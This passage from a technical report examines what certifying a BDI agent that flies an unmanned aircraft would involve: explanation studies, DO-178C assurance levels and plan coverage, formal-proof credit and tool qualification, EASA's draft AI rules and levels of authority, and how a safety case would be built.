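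Contrastive explanations shorten an answer more selectively. Winikoff generated explanations for 1,000 random agent programs and found that the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same length once the full ones exceeded about ten reasons. But the reasons are useful only if the alternative is the one the person had in mind. In one of the pancake situations, the explanation compared using a spatula to throwing the pancake into the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. That may be why participants preferred the full version. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative, but a remote pilot with 37 seconds has little time to type a question.

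*MRDrive* (2026) tried explanations that appear only on request in a driving simulator with two participants. They requested explanations in the first three dangerous situations but not in the last, an emergency stop. This sample is too small to do more than illustrate the problem that pilots may have no time to ask for an explanation when a wrong decision matters most. In an emergency, VEC123's display might do better to highlight the intruder automatically, as the controllers' display did with relevant traffic, and leave questions about the agent's reasons until afterwards.

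### Certifiers and investigators

No published study appears to have tested decision traces with certification staff or accident investigators. Most of the experiments above measured preference or people's own view of their understanding. Some measured trust, but very few measured whether people made better decisions.

The result closest to an investigator's task comes from Omeiza and colleagues' research on self-driving vehicles, which Winikoff cites. People who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than those who received ordinary ones, but they did not understand the vehicle significantly better. An investigator would also have to check the explanation against the flight-data record.

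For certifiers, the nearest work is again in air traffic control. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline that links each conflict between aircraft to the strategy the agent selected and the resulting changes to its plans. Instructors and controllers can replay it step by step to judge whether the agent chose as an expert would. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) is closer to an examiner's work, since it applies a regulated assessment framework to such agents. However, it assesses the agents' performance, and a certifier could find that an agent performs well without learning anything from its explanations.

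Researchers could test explanations on the missing audiences. They could give certification specialists several versions of the Executive, including one that fails to delete an old fuel reading, and provide decision traces to only half of the specialists. They would then compare how many faulty versions each half rejected and how many sound ones it accepted. They could also give investigators recordings of simulated accidents, some caused by a plan and others by a false sensor report, with traces for only some of the investigators. If those with traces blamed the plan more often than the others did when the sensor was at fault, the explanations would have made the investigation worse.

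## What aviation software standards require of an agent program

A certifier examining the Executive for use in a real aircraft would treat it first as airborne software. The established standards have no separate category for programs with beliefs and goals, and Fisher and colleagues observe that most existing standards contain little or nothing about autonomy. The Executive would therefore have to meet the same demands as autopilot software. The Liverpool group built it as a proof of concept, so a manufacturer would still have to do much of the work needed to meet those demands.

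### From a hazard to an assurance level

Approval starts with the aircraft's functions. Engineers work out what could happen if each function failed and classify the worst effect. Two guidelines from the standards body SAE International describe this work. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers safety assessment methods. Their current revisions, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, date from December 2023.

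The classification determines the software's assurance level, and DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives for each level. For example, the level determines how much of the program's structure the tests must exercise (structural coverage).

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, with evidence that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |
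| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | B | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or possible injuries | C | Every statement |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | D | None |
| No effect on safety | E | None, and DO-178C sets no other objectives |

An Executive that failed to respond to an oncoming airliner could cause a catastrophic accident, which suggests it needs Level A. ARP4754 allows a lower level if an independent function also protects against the accident. One of the two functions can then stay at Level A while the other drops as far as Level C. A run-time recovery function could provide this protection.

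Decisions about fuel and clearance would still lack separate protection. The most severe failure without separate protection determines the level of the whole program, unless developers can stop the program's parts from affecting each other. Isolating the parts would be difficult in Gwendolen, where all the plans share one set of beliefs.

### Requirements and traceability

DO-178C dates from December 2011, and RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists it as the current version. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as a means of compliance, but not the only one. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the European counterpart. A manufacturer could propose another method for an agent, but would have to persuade the regulator that it was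 adequate.

The standard leaves developers free to choose their programming language and working methods. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe four development steps:

1. Developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do.
2. They write low-level requirements and design the software's architecture.
3. They write source code from these.
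4. They compile the source code and load the resulting executable object code into the aircraft's computer.

After each development step, someone must verify that the result complies with the result of the previous step and that every item traces to its origin. At the higher assurance levels, someone other than the author must carry out many of these checks.

Traceability is the best argument for using a BDI program. The rule on taxi clearance might become the high-level requirement that the Executive must not taxi without clearance. The low-level requirement would be that the Executive must believe it has clearance before it requests a taxi route. The plan that requests the route has this belief in its guard, so an inspector can trace the rule to the code without knowing Java. In a conventional program, the same condition might be spread over several functions and variables.

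Tracing from code back to requirements is harder. The head-on plan stores the current flight phase, but the rule about oncoming aircraft does not require this, so the deed needs its own requirement. Polling the subsystems and deleting old fuel readings need them too. DO-178C calls these derived requirements because they come from the design. Developers have to report them to the engineers responsible for the safety assessment, who may recognise a danger to the aircraft that a programmer would miss. Brown and colleagues note that formal methods cannot show whether a derived requirement is correct or necessary, so people have to review it.

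### The credit that a proof can earn

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, provides an accepted way to replace tests with proofs. Under the previous edition of the standard, an applicant had to justify doing so as an alternative method.

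Airbus agreed with the authorities to replace some tests with proofs before the supplement existed. Its engineers specify what each function in a program must do, and a theorem prover checks the function's C code against that specification. These proofs replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. Dassault-Aviation engineers used formal tools to check that abnormal inputs could not break the assumptions in flight control software for Falcon business jets. Preparing the analysis took about a person-month, and the analysis then saved about that much work on each software release.

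Neither company was verifying a program that makes decisions in place of a pilot. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* comes somewhat closer because it applies three kinds of formal method, including model checking, to a flight guidance system.

To earn credit for the Executive, developers would have to meet several conditions that Brown and colleagues describe from the drafting of the supplement:

- The notation must have a precise mathematical definition. Gwendolen has one, although developers would also have to show that the interpreter follows it.
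- The method must be sound, which means that it never reports that a property holds when it might not.
- Developers must describe and justify every assumption, including those about the Executive's sensors, route planner and flight control system.
- A formal requirement must be a conservative version of the original rule, so that a program cannot satisfy the formula while breaking the rule.

The published head-on formula meets the last condition only if developers also verify the planner. The bad-weather formula is conservative in this respect because it is stricter than its rule.

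A proof about source code counts towards the executable code only if developers show that compilation preserves the proved property. Airbus engineers analyse the compiler's output to show this. The Executive would need more steps, because an interpreter runs the plans and a Java virtual machine runs the interpreter.

Brown and colleagues say that testing will remain mandatory for executable code. For the Executive, this would include running it on the aircraft's own computer to test its response time, memory use and handling of missing or corrupted messages. In the simulation, the Executive communicated with the flight control system over network sockets, and the connection used on the real aircraft would need tests too.

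Moy and Ledinot add that errors in software already in service tend to come from the requirements, and that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. The Executive did not poll its detect-and-avoid sensor during the approach. If no requirement covered this polling, both a proof and a test programme could still succeed.

### Source code or configuration data

The interpreter reads plans as input, so a developer could argue that the plans are configuration data, like a navigation database. DO-178C calls such data a parameter data item, which changes the software's behaviour without changing its executable code.

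Classifying Gwendolen plans as data would save little work. The data has the same assurance level as the software that uses it. Developers can verify the two separately only if they show that the software handles every valid data file correctly. That may be feasible for a table of runway lengths, but a valid file of plans could specify almost any behaviour, including a turn towards an oncoming aircraft. Developers would therefore have to verify the interpreter together with the particular plans the aircraft will use.

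The classification could affect structural coverage, because a developer who treated the plans as data might measure coverage of the interpreter alone. DO-332, the supplement on object-oriented technology, discusses interpreters under the heading of virtualization and warns against treating the interpreted program as mere data. Plans contain conditions and actions, and their order affects what the aircraft does, so a certifier would have good reason to treat them as source code.

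An operator might also want to add plans for a particular mission. The FAA says that the part of a program that users can modify should have an assurance level at least as high as the software's own. The operator's plans would therefore need as much evidence as the manufacturer's.

### What it means to cover a plan

According to Brown and colleagues, structural coverage is meant to reveal gaps in the tests, gaps in the requirements, and code that cannot or should not run. A standard coverage tool for Java would show which parts of the interpreter the tests had exercised, but not which plans. Developers could write a few artificial plans that use every feature of the agent language and cover the whole interpreter without running the head-on plan.

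They would therefore need a second measurement for the plans. DO-178C does not define one, but its criteria translate fairly naturally:

- at Level C, the tests carry out every deed;
- at Level B, they also make every guard both hold and fail;
- at Level A, they also show that each condition in a guard can change the result by itself.

The guard of the Executive's start-up plan has two conditions, so at Level A it needs three tests, one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails. The logging system that Koeman and colleagues developed for explanations could supply some of the evidence, but it would also have to record guards that fail.

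Plan coverage would reveal some errors that interpreter coverage misses. Suppose engineers added a second head-on plan that applied only during cruise and placed it below the published one. The published plan applies in any known flight phase, and the agent uses the first applicable plan, so it would never use the new one. No test could cover the new plan, and this gap in coverage would alert engineers to the mistake.

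But these criteria do not capture everything that happens inside a guard. The condition `B fuel(level, F, N)` holds whether the agent has one fuel reading or two, so tests with one or two readings count equally towards coverage, although only a test with two could expose the fuel-belief error.

When proofs replace tests of the executable code, DO-333 also replaces structural coverage with four other tasks. The table applies them to the Executive.

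| Task | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Cover each requirement completely and verify the assumptions | AJPF explores every sequence of inputs in its environment model, but developers still need evidence about the sensors and other components |
| Show that the set of requirements is complete | The 23 properties are a sample. A complete set would have to cover, for example, an intruder in each of the eleven flight phases |
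| Find unintended flows of data | Developers would have to check which beliefs can affect which decisions. A fuel reading from before taxiing that affects a later choice of route is one such flow |
| Find code that serves no requirement | People could read a few dozen plans, but they would also have to review the interpreter |

Brown and colleagues say that developers who cannot demonstrate complete requirements must use structural coverage analysis. For the Executive as published, developers would therefore still need to measure coverage after a successful run of AJPF.

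### The interpreter, memory and timing

The interpreter would be part of the flying software, so it would need the same assurance level as the plans it runs. The manufacturer would have to supply its requirements, tests and coverage results, along with evidence for the virtual machine and any Java libraries. Dennis and Farwer's formal definition of Gwendolen would be a good starting point, because each of its rules describes how one step changes the agent's state. Developers could turn those rules into requirements and tests.

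AJPF runs the interpreter during a check, so it could reveal an interpreter fault that makes the agent violate a property. But the check runs inside Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which *Model Checker for Java Programs* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2007) describes as custom-made. The aircraft would use a different virtual machine, and AJPF cannot examine that machine's faults or timing.

Ordinary Java creates two further difficulties. Its garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory automatically, may pause the program at times that are hard to predict. Many virtual machines also translate parts of a program into machine code while it runs, so some of the code that developers are supposed to verify does not exist before the flight. Safety-Critical Java, a restricted version of the language, replaces garbage collection with areas of memory that the program releases as a whole. Developers can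 also compile Java in advance. They would probably have to rewrite much of the interpreter to use Safety-Critical Java.

They would also have to calculate the longest time each reasoning cycle can take. Airbus computes such limits by analysing the executable code. In a Gwendolen agent, the time depends partly on how many beliefs, plans and unfinished intentions the interpreter has to search. If the agent can accumulate old messages without limit, its reasoning cycle has no maximum duration. The requirement to delete fuel beliefs therefore also helps limit time and memory use, but every other type of belief needs a limit too.

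The command to begin avoiding an intruder is the last of the four deeds in the head-on plan. The Executive performs one deed per cycle and needs another cycle to add the alert to its beliefs, so it needs at least five cycles after the alert arrives to issue the command. Developers could estimate the longest delay by multiplying the number of cycles by the maximum cycle duration and adding the longest wait for a poll.

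The result does not have to be very small, because the Executive in the earlier run-time assurance example had about ten seconds to respond, which should be ample for a program of this size. It is harder to show that the response can never take longer. AgentSpeak(RT), a research version of another BDI language, lets programmers specify deadlines and priorities, but developers would still need evidence that its interpreter and the aircraft's computer meet them.

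### If the model checker is wrong

AJPF could report an error that does not exist or miss one that does. Engineers can usually identify a false alarm by following the reported steps, but a missed error gives them nothing to investigate. They could then approve a faulty plan and, if they had reduced their testing because of the proof, lose the chance to find the fault later.

DO-330, the standard for tool qualification, deals with this risk. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, developers must qualify a tool if it automates, reduces or eliminates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The amount of evidence required depends on the software's level and on what a faulty tool could do. Tool qualification levels range from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5, the least.

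| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software and could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Could miss an error, and developers use its result to reduce other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

*Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* explains that a tool falls into the middle category when developers use its result to justify reducing verification that the tool does not automate, or development work that could affect the software. AJPF would need TQL-5 if it only checked that the plans satisfy their formulas. If developers of a Level A Executive also used AJPF's result to skip a different kind of check, AJPF would need TQL-4, which requires more evidence about the tool itself.

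NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* says that formal methods tools have rarely been qualified. It describes a study from 2014 to 2016 in which Kestrel Technology and its partners simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder. NASA published the materials to help applicants and certification authorities. They could help a manufacturer qualify Java PathFinder, the model checker underlying AJPF, but AJPF adds the operators for beliefs and goals and the method for checking formulas against them. A fault in the belief operator could make AJPF miss an old fuel reading even if Java PathFinder worked correctly.

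Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, investigated a way to avoid qualifying a complicated model checker. The model checker produces a certificate that records its proof, and a separate program checks the certificate. Developers qualify the separate program instead, which can be much simpler.

For AJPF, the certificate might be a list of every state it found and the steps between them. The separate program would have to confirm that the list was complete and that no path violated the formula. It would need its own implementation of Gwendolen's rules, since reusing the original interpreter could repeat its errors. Writing this second implementation would take work, but it would also independently test the interpreter.

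A manufacturer could also use AJPF without claiming certification credit for it. Engineers would still find faults such as the missing fuel deletion early in development, and they would not have to qualify the tool, but they would have to complete all the conventional reviews, tests and coverage analysis.

### Replacing the research toolchain

Another option is to translate the plans into a language that has established certification tools. Dassault-Aviation generates C code for its flight control software from diagrams, and Moy and Ledinot report that the company relies on a qualified code generator to rule out unintended data flows. A similar translator for Gwendolen could remove the interpreter and garbage collector from the aircraft. Developers could then measure structural coverage and execution time with tools made for C.

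At Level A, the translator would need TQL-1 unless developers verified its output as thoroughly as handwritten code. For AJPF's results to apply to the C program, developers would also have to show that it chose the same plans and carried out the same deeds as the Gwendolen program.

Existing research covers only parts of this task. The LISA translator that Izzo and colleagues built produces PRISM models, not flight software. Researchers have formalised the agent language GOAL in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which allows machine-checked proofs about GOAL programs but does not verify the interpreter that runs them. The Liverpool studies did not attempt to compile Gwendolen for a certified aircraft computer, verify its interpreter, measure plan coverage to DO-178C or qualify AJPF.

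The case for using BDI plans does not depend on this toolchain. A certifier could still trace a rule to a guard if the guard later became a condition in generated C code. But the number of plans is a poor guide to how much work certification takes. For the 36-plan agent in the earlier study, the plans might be the easiest part to review, and most of the work might go into the software that runs, translates or checks them.

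## What regulators ask of AI-based and autonomous aircraft

The standards for airborne software would apply to the Executive however a regulator classified it. If a regulator classified it as artificial intelligence (AI), the manufacturer might face further requirements, including some about explaining decisions. EASA has drafted the most detailed requirements of this kind. As of September 2026, its general rules were still a proposal, and its public statements did not settle whether a BDI agent would count as AI.

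### EASA's proposed rules

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements do not bind aircraft manufacturers directly, but Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. The amendment covers unmanned aircraft, among other areas.

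The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed further amendments to both regulations. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the resulting law postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. An aircraft manufacturer would still have to wait for the aviation rules to learn what applies to its product.

EASA's first step was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for the areas named in Article 108 and possibly others later. The rulemaking group that helped develop it included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

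The proposal covers data-driven systems, which learn their behaviour from examples, at the first two of EASA's levels of AI. The Executive's hand-written plans therefore fall outside it. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it has limited how critical an AI system's function may be at first, and that it does not allow a certified system to keep learning in service.

A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. The proposal was not listed in EASA's online comment tool in late July, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report from EASA's AI conference in September, still describes it as a future step. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish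 its responses.

Until the rules are final, EASA can use special conditions, which are extra requirements for design features that the normal rules do not adequately address. EASA wrote one, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after receiving a proposal to include a neural network in an aircraft system, because the specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics. The applicant must meet every applicable objective in EASA's AI Concept Paper, so published guidance can become a requirement for a particular aircraft.

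Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, from March 2024, is the latest version EASA has adopted. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, but not yet definitive guidance. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) points out that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods developers should use to meet the objectives.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning (in which software learns from rewards and penalties) and a third level, advanced automation. The announcement does not specify which symbolic programs the issue covers or what their developers would have to show.

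### Levels of authority

EASA's levels depend on how a system and its human user share decisions. EASA (2026) lists four levels, and Issue 02 divides the third into 3A and 3B. The table shows how the levels might apply to VEC123.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software gathers or analyses information that has no link to a decision | A program sorts old flight records |
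| 1 | Software assists, and a person decides and acts | The Executive suggests avoiding an intruder |
| 2 | Software can decide and act, but a person has full oversight and can override it at any time | The Executive flies while a remote pilot watches |
| 3A | Software has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely and overrides it when necessary | One remote pilot supervises several aircraft |
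| 3B | Software decides and acts without supervision | The Executive flies after the radio link has failed |

The Executive would therefore move from Level 2 to Level 3B whenever the link failed. A manufacturer would presumably have to classify it by the most authority it could have. The manufacturer could avoid Level 3B by having a simple return-to-base procedure take control whenever the link failed, but the agent would then be inactive when its decisions were most needed.

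EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, because the human user remains accountable for the operation. Level 3 needs separate consideration. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. A decision trace cannot establish who is responsible, so the applicant would have to name the person or organisation in advance.

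*Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as wanting humans to remain the only decision-makers. The association warns against rules that would give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A BDI agent is a reasonable answer to the black-box objection because its plans are explicit, but it would still make decisions that the association wants left to humans.

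### Explanations for users and experts

Issue 02 defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how a system produces its results. Operational explainability is for people using the system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. EASA wrote the objectives for machine learning, but they are also useful for assessing what a BDI agent could offer.

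An operational explanation has to help its user judge whether a decision is appropriate. EASA lists six kinds of information that such an explanation might contain. The table applies them to the head-on encounter.

| Information | What the Executive could provide |
|---|---|
| Goal of the action | "Complete the mission", which does not explain the turn |
| Usual way of reasoning | The head-on plan, which starts emergency avoidance when the alert comes on |
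| Relevant features of the situation | The alert and the current flight phase |
| Sources of data | The detect-and-avoid sensor |
| Trade-offs | None, because the plan does not weigh alternatives |
| Assumptions and context of the system's training | None, because people wrote the plans, although the assumptions behind the model checks serve a similar purpose |

The Executive's trace covers its reasoning and sources well but its goal poorly, even though EASA says that including the goal makes an explanation more useful. A programmer could fix this by making the alert create a goal to avoid a collision, which would then trigger the existing deeds. The aircraft would fly the same way, and its trace would contain a better reason, but engineers would have to repeat the model checks.

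When a system should explain an action depends on the action's consequences. In EASA's example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew first, because lowering the gear affects the aircraft's performance. In a time-critical situation, though, EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation and no benefit from one. This supports explaining VEC123's turn afterward. The user should also be able to request more detail.

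Applicants must also ensure that explanations are valid. Issue 02 suggests no method for showing this, but the manufacturer of a BDI agent could check each reason against the trace. Explicit reasons do not help with another objective, which requires the system to indicate its level of confidence in the output of any machine-learning component. A neural network might report an intruder with 60% confidence, but the Executive either believes that there is an intruder or does not. The remote pilot would not see the uncertainty unless the designer sent the confidence value to the display separately or added it to the agent's beliefs.

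EASA expects to require development and post-operational explainability at every level from 1 to 3. Operational explainability does not apply at Level 3B, where the agent has the most authority, because there is no user. EASA therefore requires no explanation during the flight at that level. An air traffic controller might want to know why an aircraft without a radio link had turned, but Issue 02 does not count anyone outside the system as a user.

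### Records of the system's behaviour

EASA asks applicants to provide a way to record the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Recording must begin no later than the system starts operating, and continue until it stops. Issue 02 describes three uses for the data:

- the operator monitors whether people are using the system safely;
- the applicant looks for behaviour that differs from what it expected when it designed the system;
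- official investigators reconstruct an accident or serious incident in order to prevent another.

The first two uses do not need a crash-protected recorder. For accident investigation, an airborne system needs memory that can survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power. The applicant must also supply the tools and documents needed to convert the data into a form people can analyse.

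EASA's suggested means of compliance specifies an accurate sequence of the system's inputs and outputs. It does not explicitly mention beliefs, goals or the chosen plan, so a full decision trace would go beyond it. A manufacturer might argue that such a trace is unnecessary, because investigators who have the agent's program, its initial state and every input in order can rerun the program and reconstruct the agent's reasons.

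Such a reconstruction would work only if the program always made the same choices from the same inputs, and if the recorder kept every poll result and the order of events. A direct trace would take more storage but would not need an exact replay. It would also make routine monitoring quicker. An operator could search many flights for intruder alerts that switched on and off several times, and find a sensor problem before it caused an accident.

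### Whether a BDI agent is AI

According to Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA defines artificial intelligence as technology that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. It defines logic- and knowledge-based AI as AI that solves problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. Examples include symbolic reasoning, expert systems, deductive engines, and search and optimisation methods.

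A Gwendolen agent matches much of this wording. It has an explicit objective, the goal `missionComplete`, and its beliefs form a small knowledge base. Matching a guard such as `B fuel(level, F, N)` against those beliefs is a simple logical inference, which can result in a decision to leave the planned route. A regulator could also find support in Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which was written for ships and counts programs that apply if-then rules as symbolic AI.

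The argument for classifying the Executive as conventional software depends on what "infers" means. A programmer decided beforehand that the Executive should avoid an oncoming aircraft, and the interpreter only finds the plan that applies. The introductory text of the AI Act excludes systems that carry out operations using rules defined solely by people, but also includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge, so lawyers could use it to support either classification.

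EASA's stated purpose also favours treating the Executive as conventional software. Issue 02 says that EASA wants to identify techniques that need more guidance than existing development assurance provides, not rule-based algorithms that regulators have already certified, and that it will define a boundary for each technique. An inspector can trace the Executive's plans to requirements in the usual way. Collision-avoidance equipment on airliners also applies hand-written rules to sensor data, so a definition that covered every such rule would include avionics that have been in service for decades. Taken literally, the example of search methods would even include AJPF.

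The definition's wording favours classifying the Executive as AI, but its purpose favours the opposite and seems the better guide for an agent with fixed plans. The hardest problem in certifying the Executive is specifying how a competent pilot behaves, and that problem comes from the job the software does. If a manufacturer rewrote the same plans as ordinary conditional statements in C, the aircraft would behave identically and the requirements for pilot behaviour would still be missing. A classification based on programming technique could therefore apply special rules to only one of the two versions. Basing the extra scrutiny on how much authority the software has would be more consistent.

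Other designs are closer to AI. An agent that ranks emergency options supplied by a planner can make a choice that nobody wrote down for that case. A route planner may use search and optimisation, which are both among EASA's examples of AI. VEC123 could therefore contain a route planner that counts as AI and an Executive that does not. If it also detected traffic with a neural network, the whole aircraft system would be AI-based under Issue 02, but its conventional parts would remain under the existing standards.

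### What the classification would change

The table compares the two outcomes for the Executive. The last column assumes that EASA applies objectives like those in Issue 02 to symbolic AI, which it might not do in the same form.

| Subject | Conventional software | Logic- and knowledge-based AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | Existing standards, including DO-178C | Existing standards plus objectives specific to AI |
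| Highest assurance level allowed | Level A | Possibly limited at first |
| Explanations for the remote pilot | General rules on the design of controls and displays | Specific objectives for content, detail, timing and validity |
| Records of decisions | Whatever the recorder rules for that aircraft require | Data needed to explain the system's behaviour |
| Ethics | No separate assessment | An ethics-based assessment |

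A limit on the assurance level could matter most. Issue 02 initially accepts supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples, only in items below Levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is Level D. Issue 02 also says developers should not reduce the level of any item within an AI component.

Suppose a neural network detects other aircraft and its failure could cause a collision with an airliner. On a literal reading of Issue 02, developers could not use an independent backup to lower the network from Level A to Level C, so EASA would not yet accept the network for that function. If EASA set a similar limit for symbolic AI, it would also reject a Level A Executive, however thoroughly engineers had verified its plans. That would be hard to justify, since EASA introduced the limits partly because it lacked experience and mature means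 of compliance for machine learning.

Classifying the Executive as AI could also benefit the manufacturer. If EASA requires valid explanations and useful records, a BDI agent already offers a good way to supply them. If the Executive is classified as conventional software, no comparable objective requires an explanation of why it chose one plan over another, so the manufacturer might receive no certification credit for the agent's explanations.

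### The FAA, the UK and international methods

Outside EASA's work, the main approaches ask less directly about reasons for decisions.

| Approach | Status | What it asks about reasons |
|---|---|---|
| FAA *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* | Plan published in 2024 | It sets no certification requirements |
| FAA Part 108 | Rule proposed in August 2025 | It concentrates on standards, performance and the operator's responsibilities |
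| UK CAA | Regulatory approach under development | The UK government's AI principles include transparency and explainability |
| Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) | In use in the EU and the UK | It asks for evidence that the risks of an operation are acceptable |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | In development in 2024, when EASA issued Issue 02 | It addresses the development of machine-learning systems |

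The FAA's roadmap distinguishes systems that finished learning before entering service from those that continue to learn. The Executive does not learn before or during service, so it fits neither category. The roadmap also advises against personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who build and use it. A manufacturer applying to the FAA should therefore make clear, as the Liverpool group does, that the agent's "beliefs" are only a metaphor.

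Part 108, proposed in 2025, would cover unmanned aircraft that fly at low altitude beyond their operator's sight. A manufacturer would declare that its aircraft meets accepted industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate, and staff would supervise largely automated flights. An aircraft that passed the required tests could probably qualify without explaining its decisions, so manufacturers would have little regulatory reason to choose a BDI agent over another program that flew equally well.

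SORA, which comes from an international group of aviation authorities, starts from the operation rather than the software. An operator assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the result determines which of six assurance levels applies. Higher levels require stronger evidence in areas such as aircraft design, crew training and emergency procedures. An operator flying over empty fields might need to show very little about how the Executive chooses its plans, but the authority would want much more for a flight over a city, and proofs about those plans could support the safety case.

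The UK introduced its own version of SORA in 2025. For aircraft certification, the CAA has republished EASA's special condition on machine learning as part of a consultation. That condition contrasts machine learning with rule-based software and would not cover the Executive's hand-written plans.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly developing the standard ARP6983/ED-324. EASA expects to use progress on such standards to complete its means of compliance. The standard could help a manufacturer justify a neural network that detects aircraft, but it would not show whether the Executive responds correctly to a detection.

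### Aircraft that developers want approved

Regulators have already certified software that makes some of a pilot's high-level decisions. In 2020, the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland system on a small passenger aircraft. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, the system chooses an airport, informs air traffic control and lands. It considers factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, as the Executive and its route planner would. However, it has authority only in an emergency, when nobody else could fly the aircraft.

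In 2023, China's aviation authority issued a type certificate for EHang's EH216-S, which carries passengers without a pilot on board and flies under supervision from the ground. This shows that a regulator can approve such an aircraft without requiring a BDI architecture.

In the United States, Reliable Robotics is seeking approval for a system that would automate a Cessna Caravan under a remote pilot's supervision. When the FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023, the company said the plan relied on existing regulations and needed no special conditions. Wisk is developing a passenger aircraft with no pilot on board and has described its decision-making software as logic-driven and based on procedures. Both companies therefore have reasons to present explicit, predictable software as an extension of familiar automation rather than as AI.

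EASA's published examples are more limited. One is a visual landing guidance system that it studied with Daedalean. Another, described in Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper*, is an experimental Boeing taxiing system that takes a clearance, plans a route and follows it, which is close to the Executive's job on the ground. At EASA's 2026 conference, one finalist in a competition for AI systems was a cockpit assistant that compares options for the crew. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the system makes its reasoning traceable and leaves decisions to the pilot.

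Approval for greater authority may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects the first at Level 3B in 2050. These dates apply to systems that EASA classes as AI, so a manufacturer that persuaded EASA to treat its agent as conventional software might not have to follow the same timetable.

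No regulator appears to have certified a BDI agent as the controller of an aircraft. Regulators have approved software that can make some of a pilot's decisions, but those approvals don't show whether a BDI agent's explicit reasons make certification easier.

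## The evidence an applicant would present

A manufacturer seeking approval for VEC123 could give a regulator the formulas, model-checking reports and simulator recordings from the Liverpool studies. It would also have to explain how these results, together with others that nobody has yet produced, show that the aircraft is safe enough. Applicants usually organise this explanation as a safety case.

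### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, the applicant argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has four main parts:

- the claim, such as "the aircraft avoids oncoming traffic while cruising";
- the argument, which divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why these are enough when taken together;
- the evidence for each smaller claim, such as a proof or a set of test results;
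- the assumptions that the argument depends on.

Engineers use the same structure for security or reliability, and the general term for it is an assurance case. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies it to an AI-based model of UK airspace. According to that paper, writing the assumptions down helps outsiders judge the argument and suggest how to fill its gaps.

The argument is the easiest part to neglect. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, distinguishes building an argument from collecting the documents a safety process generates. Webster and colleagues list three kinds of evidence they would give a regulator: the model checker's outputs, the checks that used physical distances, and the comparisons with simulated flights. Their argument is in the short notes beside each formula, which state what the sensor, planner and flight control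 system must do.

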